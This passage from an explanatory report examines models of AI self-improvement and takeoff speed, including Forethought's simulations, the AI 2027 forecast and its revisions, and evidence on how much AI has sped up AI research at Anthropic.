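Growth within a year could be small or very large even if it can never become infinite. The table shows total growth in a year for two constant gains per round. The last column gives the largest constant gain per round that would keep growth within Hall's ceiling of 3.3 a year.

| Rounds per year | Each round multiplies capability by 1.5 | Each round multiplies it by 10 | Largest gain within Hall's ceiling |
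|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 10,000 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 130 | 1 trillion | 1.11 |

With twelve monthly rounds, the result is 130 or a trillion, depending only on the gain per round. Anyone defending Hall's ceiling with monthly rounds would have to show that no round can improve AI by more than about 11%.

Ord finds it plausible that each round would multiply capability by a constant factor. If so, growth would speed up as the rounds got shorter, then become a fast exponential once they reached their minimum length. The minimum length and the constant factor would together determine the maximum growth rate, but Ord doesn't estimate either.

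The gain per round and the length of a round also depend on each other. If software improves threefold a year and developers release one new generation a year, each round brings a threefold gain. If rounds shortened to a month and the gain per round stayed the same, software would improve about 530,000-fold a year. But researchers would have to find a year's worth of improvements every month, and whether they could depends on the returns to research and the supply of computing power.

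Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to Jones's equation. In their version, the size of the AI workforce depends on how good the software was some time ago, while the difficulty of research depends on how good it is now. They prove that any fixed delay prevents the software from becoming infinitely good at a finite date, whatever the value of r.

They illustrate this with r = 1.386 and software that initially doubles about every four and a half months. Without a delay, the formula reaches infinity after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, and assuming efficiency was constant before the start, the equation gives only about a tenfold improvement by then. A thousandfold improvement takes about 33 months with the delay and 15.5 months without it.

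So a three-month delay can add well over a year, because it affects every stage of the feedback. But growth keeps accelerating. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency is multiplied by r during every delay period, so in this example the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a matching limit with a more general model. In this model, R is the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. For Jones's equation, R is the same as r. If R stays constant, the effect of a small extra improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale) can grow at most R-fold per delay period, however much money or computing power goes into research. This limits how quickly growth can accelerate, but not how high the growth rate can eventually become.

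### Training each new model from scratch

In his analysis of retraining for Forethought, Tom Davidson first estimates how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His central estimate is about five doublings without retraining, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, five doublings corresponds to an r of 1.25.

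With retraining, the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if training also takes half as long. Developers can halve the training time by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. Doubling the pace then requires six doublings in efficiency rather than five, so each speed-up takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. For example, if one doubling in efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

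The calculation treats research and training as happening one after the other. Developers can look for new algorithms while a model is training, which reduces the delay. But the calculation also assumes that they can spread training across enough chips to finish a smaller run sooner. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

Davidson also simulated a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over research when training still takes 100 days but software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining the AI continuously. The table gives the months until the formula reaches infinity:

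| Doublings in efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the duration when the first run takes 100 days and doubles it when the first run takes 30 days. The delay is larger than in the first calculation because these runs have not been shortened in advance. Part of the delay comes from splitting the computing power, which leaves only half for research.

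Forethought concludes that if training still takes three months when AI takes over the research, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless improvements that need no retraining are large. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because ten months is the time the simulation takes to reach infinity, and large gains come earlier. In the results table, the middle row with 100-day runs shows effective training compute at 13 times its starting level after 200 days, although the accompanying text gives a hundredfold increase. The productivity of the simulated AI workforce rises by the same factor. Even the lower figure is far above Hall's ceiling, which would allow slightly less than a doubling in that time.

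The simulation also sets no minimum length for a round, since retraining is continuous and keeps getting more efficient. If rounds had any fixed minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out infinite growth in finite time, and the figures in the table would be only rough guides to when growth would become extremely fast.

Developers could offset much of the delay by shortening their training runs. Cutting a 100-day run to ten days on the same chips means training with a tenth of the computation. Forethought assumes that algorithmic efficiency starts out doubling every month, and at that pace better algorithms would make up for the loss in a little over three months. The developer would take this loss only once, and later rounds would be much shorter.

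Some improvements need no new training run. Developers can write better prompts, give a model better tools, or make it cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training of an existing model, is also much quicker than training from scratch. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could allow runaway progress even though full training takes months. Ord is more doubtful about the quickest loops. An AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects these to run out soon if the underlying model never changes.

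### Waiting periods between models

A company or government could also impose a minimum length for each round. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive, has promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training. Anthropic may lengthen this period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

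Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate and imagines that only six more generations of Anthropic's models are needed once self-improvement takes off. Waiting the full 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days.

The delay could be shorter, because research doesn't stop during a wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put these rules into a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a 14-day wait after each new AI model delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are less than three waiting periods, because AI researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If each generation were ten times as good at research as the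 last, they would get much less done during the wait than they would with the new model, and the same rule would cause a longer delay.

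## How far software can improve, and the durations this implies

A model in which growth keeps accelerating needs a limit on how far software can improve. A minimum round length stops the curve from reaching infinity in finite time, but the curve still rises forever, which real software can't do. Forethought points out that no program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. The distance to the limit affects an explosion's speed as well as its size, because growth that can accelerate for longer reaches a higher top speed.

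### Learning more efficiently than a brain

Physics offers little help in finding the limit on software improvement, because it sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses, but nobody knows how little computation intelligence requires. Forethought starts instead from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. If developers spend 10^28 operations training the first AI that can do all AI research, that AI learns a ten-thousandth as efficiently as a person. Software could then improve by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it matched human learning efficiency. Forethought calls this a toy calculation and widens the answer to between two and six orders of magnitude.

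Human learning is probably far from the limit too. Forethought lists ways in which an AI could do better, with a rough factor for each:

| Advantage over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
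| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Only the first row has much measurement behind it, and most of the others are guesses. Researchers training language models found a rule that a network should get about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in it. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. That is one two-millionth of the amount needed to satisfy the rule. If the rule applied to brains, a better-balanced network could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation, but brains may follow a completely different rule.

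Multiplying the low figures gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, and multiplying the high figures gives about 90 trillion-fold. Forethought thought the higher result was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so it lowered the maximum to 10 billion-fold. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Critics object that this range is too narrow. They ask why better material couldn't improve learning 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold instead of 300-fold, and nothing in the list rules that out. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought study with Tom Houlden, accepts that the uncertainty is much wider than this range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

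The history of algorithms doesn't show how far software can improve either. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models is only 4.3 orders of magnitude. Computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, which shows that a technology can improve by nearly 13 orders of magnitude, but that gain was in hardware. The records of algorithms also leave out most new abilities, whereas Forethought's limit concerns how much more capability the same amount of computation could produce, so software may have more room to improve than the records suggest.

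Modellers therefore choose very different limits. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) compares two economic models of AI progress. One caps software at 10,000 times its present efficiency by default, and the other at a trillion times.

### A simulated explosion on fixed hardware

Forethought's simulation begins when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's computing power then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. The simulation also uses an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power, so a shortage of computing power never caps progress.

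Four inputs determine the result:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Historical data, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the brain, and guesses |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly judgement |

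In the surveys, a handful of AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be with abundant AI labour, and their answers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. The economic model gives 15 times. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AIs will already have found some of the easier improvements.

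Forethought's estimate of r starts at 1.4, the value measured for computer vision, and falls to 1.2 after two upward and three downward adjustments. Forethought measures the distance to the limit in years of progress, counting each order of magnitude as one year because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The fourth input, p, is λ from Jones's equation, reduced because research also depends on computing power. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 23% faster.

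The simulation then advances one doubling at a time. As in Jones's equation, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, but here r also falls by a fixed amount after each doubling. That amount is chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates until r falls below 1, then slows.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. It also assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and computing power for the rest. A year of overall progress is then worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings. With every input at its median, the equations give this path:

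| Years of recent AI progress completed | Months elapsed | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.55 |

In the median case, acceleration lasts less than five months and raises the pace of software progress only from 8 to about 11 times its recent level. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress, compared with 4 under a constant eightfold speed-up. Almost all of that progress therefore depends on the initial speed-up, which is estimated largely from surveys.

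These doublings aren't directly comparable with Hall's. Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI would. By that measure, with people doing most of the research, software already improves 16-fold a year, which is about five times Hall's ceiling. Forethought estimates that training efficiency alone improves fourfold a year. The rest comes from judging how many extra copies a more capable AI is worth.

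To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the four ranges:

| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and at recent rates three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute. For six years of progress, Forethought uses a rough conversion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would become 30 million much more capable AIs thinking 120 times as fast. In the median run, this takes a little over two years.

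Forethought also concludes that AI progress won't average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a major change in how AI works. This speed ceiling comes from the inputs. The range for the limit on progress stops at 16 years' worth at the recent pace, so no run can contain the 30 years' worth that such a year would require.

The limit matters most when r is high. With the other inputs at their medians, moving the limit from 11 to 22 years of progress away raises the first year's progress from 4.4 years to 5.9. But if r starts at 2.4, the same change raises it from about 10 years to about 20. When Davidson raised the maximum gain beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

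Starting the simulation earlier, while AI is still taking over the research, has a similar effect. That version uses a higher r and a more distant limit, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Adding the time needed to retrain each new AI makes little difference.

Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model holds computing power constant, which probably makes its predicted progress too slow. But it also assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, even if good training data become expensive to produce. It leaves out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over AI research, or that AI discovers much better ones.

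### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company automates its research during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long its takeoff would last by a different method. They divided the path to superintelligence into milestones and guessed how long human researchers would need for each step with no help from AI and no extra computing power. They then divided by how much AI would speed up the work, letting the speed-up grow during each step:

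| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Years for people alone to reach the next | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher but is much faster and cheaper. The superintelligent one exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company. For the whole path, the median is about a year. (It is longer than the sum of the steps because medians don't add up.)

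Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by supposing that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one. Those five years multiply cumulative research by 1.5. The next gap is twice as wide, so they assumed that cumulative research must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19, and the time with AI would rise from about four months to eleven.

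The speed-ups also depend on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 5 by multiplying guesses about the benefits of fast coding, such as fewer wasted experiments. A similar calculation gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. This felt too high to them, so they used 25, which agreed with estimates from small surveys. Their 80% range for the date of superintelligence runs from three months to more than 70 years after the superhuman coder.

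In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the method's biggest weakness is its estimate of how many years people would need to build a superintelligent researcher without AI help, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about this. No historical record shows how long it would take.

Forethought estimates that the scenario fits about six years of AI progress into eight months. It gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this median forecast. The two forecasts differ mainly over r. Kokotajlo and Lifland give much more weight to new abilities, so their figures imply an r of about 4, compared with Forethought's 1.2. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This example supports counting new abilities separately, but it doesn't show that r should be 4.

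### What changed in the revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original forecast's human-only years with estimates of how quickly AI gains research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the original forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improves. Ten doublings would then take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times in the original forecast.

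According to the AI Futures Project, most of this difference comes from the assumed rate at which AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The original forecast contained only an implicit guess at this rate. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI systems had moved from low to high human performance on various measures. This historical evidence may be a poor guide to progress beyond the human range.

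The revised model has a slower median takeoff than the original, but it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the original median. This is partly because it includes growth in computing power, which the original left out. In 17% of the simulations, research taste alone produces acceleration at least as steep as in *AI 2027*.

Lifland also found an error in the earlier model of when takeoff would begin. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely, even as the easier discoveries ran out. Correcting this and assuming smaller speed-ups from early AI systems moved the predicted start about two years later. The takeoff forecast didn't have this error because it compared people and AI working on the same step.

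The start date remains very sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the revised model has 33 parameters. Changing the one that describes whether AI's time horizon becomes easier to double as it grows can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, according to the paper.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added the time needed to train each new AI to the model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland and Halstead also used newer evidence that research taste was improving faster than they had thought. Halstead then made two adjustments by judgement. He set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because the model had omitted training time until recently and might still be missing other delays. He also capped the length of many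 slow takeoffs, because AI might speed up chip production. All three forecasters now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so their results leave out any deliberate slowdown.

### When software runs out of room

A takeoff could continue after software stopped improving quickly if AI also improved chips and built more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each kind of progress could go:

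| What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Room to improve | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI: months | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Printing new chips: many months | 10^6 | 10^18 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 10^5 | 10^23 |

The software figure again comes from comparing AI with the brain and guessing how much further AI could improve. The chip technology figure has a firmer basis in physics. It assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed for computation that destroys information. Current kinds of chip could provide only about two of the six orders of magnitude, but reversible computing, which avoids destroying information, might go beyond all six. The chip production figure depends on how much energy people could capture on Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine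 orders of magnitude.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research relies on physical tests and on specialised knowledge that is often passed from person to person, and chip production also requires capable robots. With all three feedback loops running, they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 90%, again leaving aside human obstacles. Past returns to chip research support a high figure, but combining the loops into a single probability takes judgement.

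The extra loops can produce very different durations. In one scenario, software improves a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then progress slows for years until better chips and new factories speed it up again. In another, software improves a millionfold or more in the burst, and the resulting AI shortens chip production delays so much that progress hardly slows. If software can't sustain acceleration, progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

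Today's delays don't set a permanent maximum speed either. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so eventually, about 100 times as fast as now. Their evidence is that developers could test some software improvements within a day, and that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in days. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so the population's growth rate is little guide to how quickly factories could make chips. At one doubling a day, the 12 orders of magnitude in software would take 40 days and all 23 would take 76. Davidson and colleagues also allow for faster doublings, so 40 days is not a minimum.

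## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research at the start, which forecasters have mostly had to guess. AI systems now do part of AI research, so researchers can begin to measure the speedup. They can also test for the feedback itself, because if better AI makes AI research faster, progress should exceed its earlier trend well before AI can do the whole job.

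A faster pace alone wouldn't prove that progress feeds on itself. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then stopped getting more helpful, progress would continue at twice the old rate. With strong feedback, each better generation of AI would raise the rate again. Weaker feedback could be hard to detect, because growth doesn't accelerate unless r is above 1.

### From lines of code to faster progress

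People often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on a task, the output of each researcher, and the speed of AI progress as a whole. AI could write all of a company's code without saving any time if engineers spent as long writing instructions and checking the results as they used to spend writing code. Faster coding also speeds up only part of a researcher's work. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs.

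The table below quantifies these steps. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. Output per researcher is then the square root of coding speed. The table also assumes that, with computing power fixed, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, also applies. Finally, it assumes that software accounts for half of overall progress and that the other half doesn't speed up.

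| Coding speed | Output per researcher | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 54 | 7.4 | 3 | 2 |

In every row of the table, AI might write 80% of the code. If coding becomes twice as fast, overall progress speeds up by only about 10%. To double the speed of overall progress through coding alone, AI would have to make coding 54 times faster.

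### Trials and surveys

Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure time saved. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistake still matters because many later figures rely on workers' own estimates of their speed.

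METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the trial's problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

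These figures are probably too low. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most tended to drop out of the trial. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up, but that the trial couldn't show by how much.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's beliefs. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true, since someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but might never have bothered to build it without AI.

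### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

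Kwa estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Under the assumptions behind the table above, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are moderately better or worse substitutes. If they couldn't substitute for each other at all, researchers could at most double their code output before the other half of their work limited them. An eightfold rise in code is therefore evidence that researchers can substitute coding for other work to some extent.

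This inference depends on researchers writing extra code only when it is worth their time. The code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by that factor leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives 1.8 to 2.1 times as much output per researcher as before. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5 times, which would make overall progress about a third faster by the table's method.

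Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, the AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

AI has also improved more at carrying out research than at choosing what to do. One of Anthropic's tests is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also had models suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had chosen poorly. Another model, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points,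 where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic has since published a broader measure of automation. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright (2026), tracks how much of the work AI performs across 378 categories of model research. The scale for rating automation comes from Epoch AI, which had proposed a standard list of AI research tasks modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

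A catalogue like this shows which work is left for people, but the share of categories AI has taken over doesn't directly determine how much faster research goes. If AI completely took over 340 of the 378 categories, and the other 38 had taken up 10% of people's hours, then by Amdahl's law people could do ten times as much research. They could do only twice as much if those 38 had taken up half their hours.

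Epoch AI, an outside organization, estimated coding output at OpenAI from changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. This doesn't show how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research, and the models may misjudge the time a person would need.

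### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is far above the figure the table gives for an eightfold gain in coding speed.

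According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

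Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress must become two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

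Kwa's estimate for the spring was a quarter of Cotra's. Either AI became much more helpful over the summer and helped with far more than coding, or something else contributed to the doubling.

Growth in computing power for experiments may explain some of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and experiment compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

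If AI makes research more productive and a company buys more computing power as a result, that purchase is still part of a feedback loop. But the loop depends on chips and money, so it would be missing from a software intelligence explosion.

The speed-up could also have come from a new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In a comment on the METR findings, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance accounts for most of the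 remaining speed-up.

The scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

The evidence that the pace has increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for why. But if AI assistance accounts for even a third of a doubling in pace, Hall's assumption that software progresses at a fixed rate already looks wrong.

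Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data can't establish that the returns to research are high enough for that.

### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons cover a longer period and models from many companies. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours. These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and the model itself might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

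METR's estimates of the growth in time horizons have become faster:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

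Much of the fall in doubling time came too early for AI assistance to have contributed much to it, even though feedback would produce such a fall. The 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found in time horizons dates from October 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and before then AI wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

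It is also unclear whether growth has sped up since. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, already put recent growth at about tenfold a year, the same as the November figure. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. If that slowdown has begun, AI assistance may be making up for it. The two estimates could also match because they cover overlapping periods.

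Changes in the tasks make such comparisons harder. METR explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so they became too easy to measure the best models. Anthropic cites a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while the November figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks. Together, the two figures would imply a doubling about every seven months, half the speed that METR reports, but the change in tasks may explain the apparent slowdown.

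The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. METR's latest evaluation included work that requires more judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

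### How to recognise feedback

Several causes could shorten the doubling time, but they should produce different patterns:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| More computing power | Progress speeds up when growth in training or experiment compute does |
| More staff | Total progress speeds up, but progress per researcher does not |
| A new training method | One change of pace at each company that adopts it, mainly on the skills it trains |
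| Changed tasks | The acceleration disappears when old and new models attempt the same tasks |
| Feedback from AI | Progress keeps speeding up as companies' internal models improve, even with staff and computing power held constant |

To look for the last pattern, outsiders would need data on staff, experiment compute and internal models from several companies over several years. If feedback is strong, companies with the best internal models should speed up first, and their rivals should follow when they get comparable ones. A company could also run an experiment by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others. The teams would need separate compute budgets and would have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the experiment ended.

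Even good data might not reveal the early stages of an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Suppose that time horizons now double in 3.6 months and that feedback makes growth 5% faster after each doubling. After a year, time horizons would be only 16% longer than under steady growth, a difference too small to detect in such noisy data. Yet if the pattern continued, the formula would give infinite time horizons in a little over six years.

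## Past accelerations in the economy and in single technologies

We can't tell from a few years of AI data whether growth will keep accelerating, but the record of world output goes back much further. Economic growth has sped up greatly at least twice, when farming spread and during the Industrial Revolution. If AI caused a third acceleration of similar size, we could use the earlier two to estimate how fast the economy would grow.

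### Hanson's growth modes

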